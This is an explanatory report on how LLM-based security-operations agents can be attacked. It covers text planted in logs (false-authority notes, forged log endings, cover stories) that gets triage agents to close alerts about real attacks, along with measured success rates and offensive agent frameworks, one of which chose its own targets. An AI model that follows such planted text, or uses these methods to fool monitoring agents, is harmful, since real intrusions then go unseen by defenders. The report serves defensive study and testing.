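# Resilience of LLM-based defensive agents against AI-driven attacks and multi-agent malware

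## Defensive agents and what resilience means

A defensive agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate security evidence and recommend or take protective action. Most work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. Much of the work in a SOC is reading sign-in records, emails that staff have reported, the output of monitoring software, and files that might be malicious. Language models do this quickly, and vendors now sell agents that do part of this work.

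Attackers also use language models. In an agentic offensive framework, model-driven agents automate stages of an intrusion. In multi-agent malware, several such agents divide the work and share results. Some malicious files also contain text meant for the defender's model to read. A SOC that relies on an agent must therefore defend that agent as well. The agent is resilient if the SOC can still do its job when someone attacks the agent along with everything else the SOC protects.

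### From an event to a contained attack

Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says every security operations centre (SOC) works in the same few stages. It collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to the real threats.

Suppose an attacker tries a few common passwords against every account in a company and gets into one. The attacker then creates a mailbox rule that hides certain replies, so that the account's owner will not notice a fraudulent exchange about an invoice. Each of these acts is an event. The identity and mail systems record the events as log entries, with details such as the time, account, network address and name of the new mailbox rule. The entries go into the SIEM (security information and event management), the central store where the SOC collects and searches its logs. Detection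 rules run over that store, and two of them produce alerts, one for the burst of failed sign-ins and one for the odd mailbox rule.

Most SOC responses start with an automated alert. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said their team responds to alerts from security software on individual machines, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users. Fewer (63%) named evidence found by the team's own threat hunters.

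The next step is triage, deciding which alerts need an analyst's attention and which the SOC can close. An agent triaging the mailbox-rule alert searches the SIEM for the account's other sign-ins, looks up the network address in a threat-intelligence service, reads the rule and writes a verdict with reasons. If the verdict is "malicious", the SOC moves to containment, which limits the intrusion by blocking an address, isolating a machine or resetting an account, for example. An analyst, a fixed script called a playbook, or the agent may carry this out.

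An agent differs from a bare model in that it runs in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes a bare model as taking one prompt and returning one response. An agent observes, picks an action, runs it, reasons over the result and repeats. In the example, each lookup is one turn of the loop, and its result is added to the text the model reads on the next turn. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds three components that persist outside the loop: the agent's memory, its interface to tools and, where several agents share the work, the channel that carries messages between them. All three can hold text that came from an attacker.

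### What agents do in SOCs now

Triage is the job with the clearest evidence of use. Microsoft sells a triage agent that starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as malicious. As of May 2026, the version for reported phishing emails was generally available, and the versions for cloud and identity alerts were in preview. The agent needs read access to security data (and to email content, for phishing) and the right to manage alerts. These permissions don't let it isolate a machine, but the right to manage alerts is enough to remove a real attack from the analysts' queue.

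Google's equivalent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds, according to *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026). These are the vendor's own figures for volume and speed, reported without an error rate.

Incident response products are newer, and the authority they give agents varies more. The Security Analyst Agent, which Microsoft (2026) announced at that year's RSA Conference, runs multi-step investigations and hands prioritised findings to people. Google's containment product, still in preview in June 2026, pairs agents that gather evidence with deterministic playbooks and leaves high-impact actions under analysts' control. Blackpoint Cyber's agent has more authority and is meant to contain high-confidence identity threats on its own. It has been generally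 available since July 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

Fewer products have been released for file analysis, in which an agent examines a suspicious program and classifies it. Cloud Wars described a Microsoft agent for this task as a prototype. Researchers have been more active. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system that recognises attackers' techniques in compiled malware, and a 2025 benchmark, CyberSOCEval, that tests models on malware analysis and threat intelligence.

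It is harder to tell how widely defensive agents are used. Of the 444 security staff in Crowley's survey, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of SOC operations. Both figures cover far more than language-model agents, so they are best read as upper bounds on agent use. The gap between them matters more than either figure because it consists of analysts who use such tools individually, often with no agreed way of checking the output. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, found similar attitudes in November, with AI fast becoming a mainstay but trust in it lagging.

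Shahriar and colleagues grade agents by how much authority they hold. A Level 0 agent only recommends, a Level 1 agent assists a human operator, a Level 2 agent executes parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points, and a Level 3 agent plans and acts from end to end with little or no human intervention. The level does not depend on the model's ability, so the same model can be used in both a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent. They surveyed 274 papers on offence and defence and found that the vast majority of defensive agents keep a human in the loop, and that those with authority to act mostly have it for low-risk tasks such as alert handling.

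"Low-risk" is a fair description if the agent's mistakes fall at random across thousands of mostly harmless alerts, but much less so if an attacker can influence which alert the agent gets wrong.

### Why evidence can mislead the model

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to examine as one stretch of text. A database engine, by contrast, can take a query and a user's input separately, through a parameterised query, so that nothing in the input can ever run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no such mechanism. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and has no separate category for "data".

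This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what a model does by placing text in material it will read. The attacker needs no access to the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In a SOC, a similar line could sit in any attacker-controlled field, meaning a part of a log, file or message whose content the attacker can choose, such as the name of the mailbox rule in the invented intrusion.

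Developers can make injection harder by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, marking off untrusted passages, or scanning for suspicious phrasing. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and thinks there is a good chance that no fix will ever be as thorough as parameterised queries were for SQL injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the same cause: agent software combines text from many sources into one context, and the model cannot reliably tell where a passage came from or what authority it carries.

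Removing every hidden instruction would not fully protect an agent. Xu and colleagues treat false evidence as a separate weakness, because an attacker can distort an agent's conclusions without issuing any command. For example, a log entry might suggest that strange sign-ins belong to a scheduled security test. This is a cover story, false but plausible information that makes malicious activity look authorised. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it because it contains none. Human analysts fall for cover stories too. The difference is perhaps that an analyst can ring the person who supposedly ordered the test, whereas an agent can check only what its tools reach.

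A SOC cannot keep hostile text away from its models, as most builders of AI systems can at least try to do, because that text is the evidence it has to examine. David C relays a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model that reads emails from strangers should therefore have no privileged tools. Taken literally, the rule would forbid an agent that reads reported phishing emails and then closes the alerts about them. SOCs that deploy such an agent have chosen, knowingly or not, to accept the risk and limit it by other means. David C prefers deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

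### Three ways to defeat a defensive agent

An attacker can deceive the agent into missing an attack, outrun or overload it, or make it harm the organisation it protects.

Attackers deceive a defensive agent by putting injected instructions or a cover story in the evidence it examines, leading it to a wrong verdict. If a triage agent closes alerts it judges harmless, a false alarm it leaves open wastes some of an analyst's time, but a real attack it closes may never be seen by a person. Errors can also compound. Xu and colleagues describe how an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later step, so one misleading log entry near the start can bias a whole investigation.

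An attacker can outrun a defensive agent without deceiving it. Google's M-Trends 2026 report put the time between an initial intrusion and the handoff to a second group of attackers at 22 seconds, down from eight hours three years earlier, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A handoff is not yet damage, so the figure does not measure how long a defender has to respond. Still, Google's 60-second investigation takes nearly three times as long as the handoff. Defenders also have to handle many alerts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, puts the load on a mid-sized organisation at 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. No SOC gives every alert ten minutes, but the calculation helps explain the appeal of agents. At a minute per alert, the same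 load takes 75 hours of agent time, which a few agents working in parallel can clear in a day. An attacker who can trigger alerts with little effort can increase that load.

The remaining danger comes from the agent's own powers. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. If a defensive agent can isolate machines, false evidence against a payroll server might be enough to make it take payroll offline, without the attacker ever touching the server. Nie and colleagues concluded from their 100 papers that researchers have built agents that can act but do not yet have bounded authority or auditable behaviour. That shortfall would do the most harm where an attacker can misdirect an agent's powers in this way.

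Reducing one of these dangers tends to increase the other. Letting the agent act without waiting for approval helps it respond to a fast attacker, but an attacker may be able to misuse any power the agent gains this way. Requiring a person to approve every action removes most of that power but brings back the delay. Much of the design of a defensive agent aims for a better tradeoff between speed and the risk of misuse.

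### Resilience and accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cyber resiliency by four goals: to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble with the computing a system depends on, whether the cause is an attacker, an unusually heavy load or a power failure. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* assumes that the adversary will get past the defences and stay for a long time. If nobody can rule out prompt injection, it is sensible to assume that some of it will succeed against LLM-based defensive agents too.

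NIST defines anticipating as maintaining informed preparedness, which includes having plans for investigating an attack before one arrives. Withstanding means continuing essential functions despite the adversity, and NIST adds that this goal makes sense even if nobody has detected the attack. This matters for a defensive agent because a SOC whose agent has been deceived may show no sign of an attack. The SOC's essential functions are to get evidence of a real attack to someone who can act on it and to keep containment possible. The agent's own uptime is not essential. A SOC could lose its agent's judgement entirely and still withstand the attack, provided that closed alerts remain recoverable and analysts or fixed rules can take over.

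Recovery means restoring functions during and after an attack. NIST says a key challenge is deciding how much to trust what has been restored. Restarting an agent's software is easy, but someone must also work out which of its past verdicts were wrong and whether the attacker's text is still in its memory. Adaptation means changing functions or supporting capabilities as the technology, the organisation or the threat changes. For an agent, the technology changes each time its owner replaces the model.

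The usual measure of a triage agent, the share of past alerts it judges correctly, captures none of this. If 1,000 alerts arrive in a day and five belong to real attacks, an agent that closes all of them is right 99.5% of the time. Counting missed attacks separately fixes that problem, but a deeper one remains because the attackers in past alerts did not know about the agent. A new attacker may know about it and may keep trying. If a given piece of misleading text has a 30% chance of getting an alert closed, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. David C notes that attackers will probably have to hone their attacks, so failed attempts give the defender a chance to notice. Whether anyone is looking for them depends on the whole SOC,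 which the model's accuracy score does not measure.

NIST's goals suggest an order of work for anyone building or judging such a defence. The first step is to establish what offensive agents can do at present, and how fast. The next is to keep attacks visible when an agent triages alerts, since triage is the job agents most clearly do already. Suspicious files need separate treatment because the attacker may have written everything in them. So do the memory, tools and messages through which one bad input can spread. The defender can then decide which containment actions an agent may take alone, and how to respond in time when attacks are fast and numerous. Some attacks will still succeed, so the SOC needs a way to notice a subverted agent and restore the defence. It should also test the whole arrangement against attackers who adapt before relying on it.

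## Describing the attacker a defensive agent will face

A vendor's claim that a defensive agent resists attack means little until someone specifies the attacker. A threat description lists what the attacker can see, write, query and change, how fast it acts, and whether it can learn what the defence decided. Testers can then run the agent against an attacker with those abilities, and a buyer can ask which abilities the vendor's tests left out.

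### What to put in a threat description

In the hypothetical mailbox intrusion, the attacker at first sees only what the company exposes to the internet and what the agent's vendor has published about its product. Once inside the mailbox, the attacker can also read old correspondence, perhaps including the security team's notices to staff.

The fields the attacker can write into here include the name of the mailbox rule, the text of emails sent from the account, and the user agent, which is the string a program uses to identify itself to a web server. The attacker also chooses when to sign in, but the company's server records the time, so that field can't carry a false explanation.

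Querying means getting the agent to examine material on demand. If staff have a button for reporting phishing, anyone with a stolen staff account can feed the agent as many emails as the system accepts. An attacker might also buy the same product and practise on a private copy, where the defender can't see the failed attempts.

Some attackers can change what a defensive agent relies on as well as add to it. With administrator rights, an attacker may be able to delete logs, switch off the software that produces them or edit the agent's instructions. An attacker with only a stolen mailbox can do almost none of this. It helps to describe attackers with and without administrator rights separately, since few defences work equally well against both.

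The useful measures of an attacker's speed are the interval between attempts and the time the attacker needs to reach an objective. The number of organisations under attack at once matters too, because it affects how much outside help a victim can expect.

An attacker can infer a SOC's verdicts from its actions. If the company resets the password ten minutes after the attacker creates the rule, someone or something probably judged the rule malicious, and if the account still works the next day, the rule probably passed. The earlier calculation of an attacker's chances over ten attempts treated the attempts as independent, but an attacker who can see which ones fail can improve on those chances by dropping an approach that isn't working.

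### How an attack framework works

An agentic offensive framework runs a loop much like the defensive agent's own. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), an operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs tools, reads the results and picks the next move, working on many targets in parallel.

The best-documented example is ARTEX, an open-source tool that its developer released in July 2026 for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation asks testers to break into its own systems. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how it turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands, which specialised agents then execute. ARTEX relies on outside models, so attackers can switch if one provider cuts them off. Copies controlled by attackers mostly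 used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models being capable and fairly cheap, and showing no observable guardrails when the operator presents the job as a penetration test. The low price also means attackers can afford many failed attempts.

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop in an isolated Windows network and separated its parts. A model planned the tasks, an orchestrator turned each into commands, and another agent ran them. A second instance of the same model then judged from the results whether the task had succeeded. The planner could move on, try another procedure or give up.

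The attack started from a foothold inside the network and targeted a protected file. It consisted of nine tasks in one scenario and ten in a harder one. The agents completed more tasks when experts wrote the plan than when they planned for themselves. They often failed either way, largely because of malformed commands, unstable software and mishandled credentials. These failures offer some reassurance to a defender with one network, but an attacker with hundreds of targets can move on when the agents get stuck.

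Attack frameworks are also noisy. The FBI says ARTEX's traffic is conspicuous enough to trigger alerts, and Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google similarly thinks such tools trade stealth for speed. A triage agent would therefore probably face a burst of alerts rather than a single faint signal. It might still close the alert that matters, and the FBI warns that the attacker may finish before defenders can coordinate a response.

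### What investigators have seen

The first public report of an agent attacking many organisations came from Anthropic in November 2025. Spies had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to coordinate intrusions against more than 30 targets. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, the agent mapped the targets' exposed systems without human guidance and exploited vulnerabilities with custom code. Bricklayer's *Inside the First Multi-Agent AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* adds that the agent gave tasks to specialised sub-agents while people set the strategy. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* finds that the attack closely followed established methods but moved much faster. Palo Alto Networks, Bricklayer and CYFIRMA all sell security services and have some interest in a dramatic account.

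This was unusual at the time. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes attackers becoming more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. A year later, AI agents were a routine concern for governments.

On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert on five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA found that the frameworks increase speed and scale, letting attackers reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The alert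 does not separate attempts from break-ins. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

The reports that CISA cites mostly support its finding about techniques. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Its guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes these attacks to old problems such as credentials left in code repositories and missing authentication. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives remediation advice for these fast intrusions and says that in September only the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a financially motivated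 group began using ARTEX in October. Microsoft's later post, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), lists six groups that used ARTEX to speed up their existing workflows.

The Cairn framework may have helped attackers do more than exploit known weaknesses faster. Greig relays a report from Amazon that Chinese hackers using Cairn allegedly discovered a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaching several universities in Asia.

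The most useful speed figure comes from an attack on ConnectWise, a software supplier. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to a group it calls Storm-0940, which The Hacker News describes as aligned with the Chinese state. In several of the attacks, the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged cloud access in under three hours. The FBI gives the same figure but cites the same source for it as for the ConnectWise case, so this is probably not independent confirmation. Greig reports that Canadian officials also described incidents that took less than three hours. In an earlier case described by Google, attackers planned, built and ran a mass credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

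Individual steps take far less time. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that agents adapted their actions within seconds in cases that Italy's incident response team observed.

The attacks' success rate is harder to establish. According to the FBI's notice of 13 November, the ConnectWise attackers accessed the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft reports that they attempted to sign in to that many, and JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the FBI notice from six days later, also has "attempted sign-ins". It seems safer to claim only that the attackers attempted to sign in. In a separate ARTEX campaign, the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 200 targeted organisations and found that the attackers planted malware at nine, or fewer than 5%.

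Switzerland's figures look much worse. Its National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded. Three of the five were against critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, without major disruption. Four in five is a poor estimate of an attack's chance of success, because the victims included small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that repels an attack has less reason to report it or may never notice it. CrowdStrike's count is a better guide because it includes organisations where the attack failed, though it covers only one group's campaign.

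Counts of tools are an even weaker measure of success. The FBI cites researchers who had found over 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet by early November. A later count, through 24 November, reached 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code on 8 October. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Still, the later count shows that withdrawing a popular framework does little to stop its spread.

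The amount of human direction in these attacks varies. The Hacker News writes that in the campaigns documented so far, humans chose the targets and oversaw the runs. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts a counterexample from an analysis that Palo Alto Networks published in July 2026. An operator sent one instruction, and the agent, running on a DeepSeek model, picked its own targets. The agent also started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the whole operation to researchers. Google described an attack with a system called exploit_agent in November as the first to be fully automated. A defender shouldn't count on a pause between steps while a person decides what to do next.

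### Where the model runs

In the ARTEX campaigns, attackers operate the agents from outside the victim's systems. The model runs on a provider's servers or the attacker's own, and the framework sends commands to the victim's systems over the network. This arrangement has by far the most evidence from real attacks. According to the FBI, the programs attackers left on victims' machines included ordinary open-source remote-access tools. A defensive agent that examined one of those files might find no sign of AI in it.

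Malware that queries a model while running is a separate category. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) defines it as malware in which a model takes part in decisions on the infected machine, for example by interpreting what the program finds there and choosing what to do next. If the malware calls a remote model, it creates network traffic that a defender can look for, and it sometimes depends on a credential that the provider can revoke. Malware that carries its own model avoids both problems but is larger and harder to update.

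In February 2026, Check Point Research judged that such malware was largely experimental and had limited practical impact, and found that conventional code could easily do much of the same work. Google has since analysed PROMPTSPY, malware that uses a model to interpret the state of a system and generate commands. PROMPTSPY is a working example, but it doesn't establish how common such malware is or that it does more harm than the conventional kind.

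An attack can also involve several coordinating agents, wherever the models run, and some real attacks have. The 2025 espionage campaign used sub-agents, and ARTEX assigns work to specialised agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting multi-agent frameworks. These campaigns are multi-agent malware by the broad definition used here, but in the ARTEX and espionage cases a central framework assigns the work. A group of model-driven programs that spread across a victim's machines, share findings and keep working after losing contact with their controller would be harder to stop. Neither CISA nor the FBI reports such a group, and Mamun and colleagues' laboratory agents also relied on a central planner.

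For containment, the central planner matters more than the number of agents. If a SOC isolates one infected machine, a planner outside the network keeps everything it has learned, including any passwords. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the common signs of these attacks. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term.)

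### Whether attackers target the defence

Attackers take security software into account. CISA tells defenders to watch for disabled security tools, and the FBI describes attackers who listed which Windows machines lacked a particular endpoint-protection product. Neither is evidence that anyone deceived a defensive model. Attackers have long switched off or avoided security software, and they can do so without knowing whether a language model reads its output.

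The FBI's December notice warns that attackers may alter their user-agent strings to include friendly words that suggest an authorised security scan. The FBI does not claim that the words are meant for a model, and they might be aimed at a human analyst or a simple filter, but a triage agent would read them too. The suggestion is plausible because ARTEX was released for authorised testing and, according to WWT's *Hexstrike-AI*, HexStrike began as a tool for defenders. A genuine test with either tool could produce much the same traffic as an attack.

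Some attackers also practise against defensive products. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes one who, by June 2026, was using AI to repeatedly test ways past endpoint protection, with people still in charge. An attacker with a copy of a defensive agent could test against it in the same way. Some malware contains text meant for an analyst's model to read, which is more direct evidence that attackers expect to face such agents.

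No confirmed compromise of a deployed defensive agent appears in CISA's alert, the FBI's notices, or The Hacker News and Greig's coverage of the recent attacks. The FBI warns that hidden prompts in emails or customer tickets can trick an organisation's internal AI tools into unauthorised actions, but it cites no actual case. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because a deceived agent may leave no sign of an attack, and investigators who later find an intrusion may record only that nobody responded in time. Attackers may also have had little need to deceive such agents while missing authentication and exposed passwords still let them in. If so, they may try harder to do so as organisations fix those weaknesses and rely more on agents.

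### A worked example

The table below describes the attacker that the triage agent faces in the invented intrusion. It assumes the attacker runs a framework like ARTEX from outside and has access to one employee's mailbox but no administrator rights. The last column separates what investigators have observed from what the defender has to assume.

| Ability | What the attacker can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
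| See | Read the mailbox and the vendor's public documentation, but not the agent's instructions or the alert queue | Assumed from the account's permissions |
| Write | Choose email text, mailbox-rule names and user agents | FBI reports altered user agents; the rest follows from how mail systems work |
| Query | Report emails from the stolen account, and practise on a private copy of the product | Assumed; ZeroFox reports practice against endpoint protection only |
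| Change | Alter nothing in the SIEM directly, though planted text may reach the agent's memory | Assumed; with administrator rights, add the disabled security tools that CISA warns of |
| Speed | Revise a failed attempt within seconds and reach privileged access in under three hours | Observed, according to The Hacker News and Microsoft |
| Observe verdicts | Infer them from whether the account still works | Assumed; the Swiss agency reports that agents switch methods when defences respond |

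The defender should revise this description whenever the agent's powers change. If the agent can only close alerts, the attacker sees little difference between a closed alert and one waiting for an analyst. Once the agent can also reset accounts on its own, the attacker learns from each reset, within minutes, that an attempt has failed. A framework that works by trial and error can use that information in its next attempt.

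## Keeping attacks visible when an agent triages alerts

A real attack becomes an erased case when the SOC detects it but a triage agent closes every alert about it, leaving nothing in the analysts' queue. Attackers can encourage this by writing misleading text into the evidence, so the SOC needs to know which parts of the evidence they can write to.

### Fields an attacker can write

Many log fields record whatever the sender supplied. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, user agents, submitted form data, DNS lookups and attempted usernames. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) adds application error messages, which usually repeat the input that caused the error. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) includes fields that an attacker inside the network can set. The table combines these lists with the email fields from the invented mailbox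 intrusion.

| Log | What the attacker can choose | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Requested address, user agent, submitted data | None |
| Sign-in | Attempted username | None |
| DNS | Name looked up | None for a public server, otherwise a foothold |
| Application errors | The input that caused the error | Ordinary use of the application |
| Email | Headers and text; names of mailbox rules | None for a message, a stolen mailbox for a rule |
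| Programs on a machine | File path and command line | Ability to run a program |
| Change and access records | Titles of code changes, reasons given for emergency access | A stolen staff account |

When an outsider's sign-in fails, the SIEM still records the username they entered, and a request that attacks a web server can also include text meant for the model that will examine it.

The list will differ between organisations because logging software may shorten or drop some fields. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes tracing planted text through a real company's systems to find which fields survive ingestion into the SIEM and influence an agent. A SOC can do a simple version of this by putting a harmless marker string in each field and checking which markers appear in the text its model receives.

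An agent can check a claim it finds in these fields against records that are harder to forge, such as server timestamps, the on-call schedule and the list of company devices.

### Instructions, false authority and forged structure

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang reported how four kinds of planted text affect GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The first is a direct instruction meant to override the model's task. The second, false authority, presents the text as a note from the security team. The third, forged structure, imitates the end of the log and adds an official-looking verdict. The fourth disguises an instruction as encoded data.

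The model had three tasks: labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. Pandey and Bhujang also compared four setups. The first had no defence. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter for suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a rule limiting the output to a few fixed answers. This made 48 combinations, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless entries, all synthetic.

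An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, wrote a summary that omitted or downplayed the attack, or recommended no action. The table gives the success rate with no defence, then with restricted output, the strongest defence on average.

| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
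| Forged structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Disguised instruction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Planted direct instructions never changed a label, perhaps because developers train models to resist that familiar pattern. False authority got 68% of the malicious entries labelled benign. The model could evidently recognise these attacks when the planted text was a direct instruction, so the 68% probably reflects the false authority rather than difficulty in the logs.

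Forged structure corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries but almost never produced an explicit benign label. Software that checks summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures, and an analyst might miss them too. *RAVEN* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which an analyst must approve the agent's verdict before the software proposes any countermeasure. This approval step is sensible, but it offers less protection if the analyst reads only the agent's report and the report leaves out the attack.

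Average attack success across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted output. The remaining successes come almost entirely from false authority and forged structure, because none of the defences reliably removes the false claim from the model's input. Tags mark the claim as data, a filter catches only phrases on its list, and restricting the output takes effect after the model has processed the claim. With tags alone, false authority changed 15% of labels. Restricting the output as well raised this to 33%, which Pandey and Bhujang attribute to the narrower choice leading the model to label more alerts benign.

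The average also understates the risk, because five of the twelve results behind it are zero and an attacker has no reason to use text that doesn't work. The mean for false authority and forged structure alone is 23.5%, and an attacker's best choice for each task succeeds in 20% to 38% of cases.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicts the model's responses from published research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct instructions would change labels 92% of the time when no defense was in place, but the rate with the live model was 0%. Across the three tasks, predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.47, and the average error was 22 to 30 percentage points. The prediction was close in one case, forged structure in summaries with no defense (95% predicted, 96% observed). A SOC can use such a simulator to check that its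 test software runs, but it needs to test the live model to learn whether the agent is safe.

Other experiments suggest that instructions planted in logs can still work. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and 76.4% when the text was split across several entries to get past filters that inspect one entry at a time. Layered defences cut the success rate to 8.4%. The models, planted text and measures of success differ from Pandey and Bhujang's, so it would be rash to assume that direct instructions no longer matter.

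The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. In April 2026, Shah gave eight models tools for running commands and asked them to debug cloud logs that contained planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Text that resembled a routine repair procedure worked better than text that was obviously an attack. GPT-4o resisted one obvious example in all five trials and followed a disguised one in all five. Microsoft's commercial filter flagged one of 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log. Telling the agents to report problems without fixing anything cut the rate at which most models ran the command to almost zero, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials.

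### Attacks that triage erased

These experiments measure whether text changes a model's answer. Testing whether the SOC loses track of an attack requires following the attack from the first log entry to the analysts' queue. Canale did this in November 2026 with a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure.

The default simulation has 200 people, 343 devices, 23 services and 35 kinds of log, and produces about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as stolen accounts, abuse of emergency access and theft of model weights, and recorded which events belonged to each attack. The simulation also includes harmless activities that resemble attacks, such as incident response, nightly backups and new software. Each run generates a different world from a random seed.

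The simulation matches some patterns in public data, but its people are too uniform and its logging is unusually complete. It also contains far more attacks than a real company of the same size would expect, with about 49 a day in the worlds used for triage. Canale describes good results from the simulation as best cases.

In the main triage experiment, 73 attacks began during the scored period of a day and a half. Software that combined signals from many detectors raised at least one alert for 39 of the attacks. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the underlying events, and background such as the person's role and working hours. The system closed any alert that the model called benign with at least 70% confidence.

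| Triage method | Attacks still visible, of 73 | Attacks erased, of 39 detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 | n/a | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with a policy check | 28 | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe signals sent straight to analysts | 30 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 with tools to investigate further | 30 | 9 | 9.3 |

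Recall, the share of all attacks that analysts could still see, fell from 53% to 37% with Gemini 4 and to 30% with flash-lite. Precision, the share of remaining alerts that concerned real attacks, rose from 57% to 88% with both models. A SOC manager who tracked only precision would think triage had improved.

An attack disappears from the queue only when none of its alerts remain open, so the number of wrongly closed alerts can differ from the number of lost attacks. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that gave it evidence of an attack. Some of those attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but 12 had none and disappeared from the queue.

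Neither model cited an event that was absent from the alert, and when Canale reran flash-lite, all 169 of its verdicts stayed the same. Its mistakes were therefore repeatable errors of judgement, which asking the same model again would not have caught. Without background information, flash-lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21.

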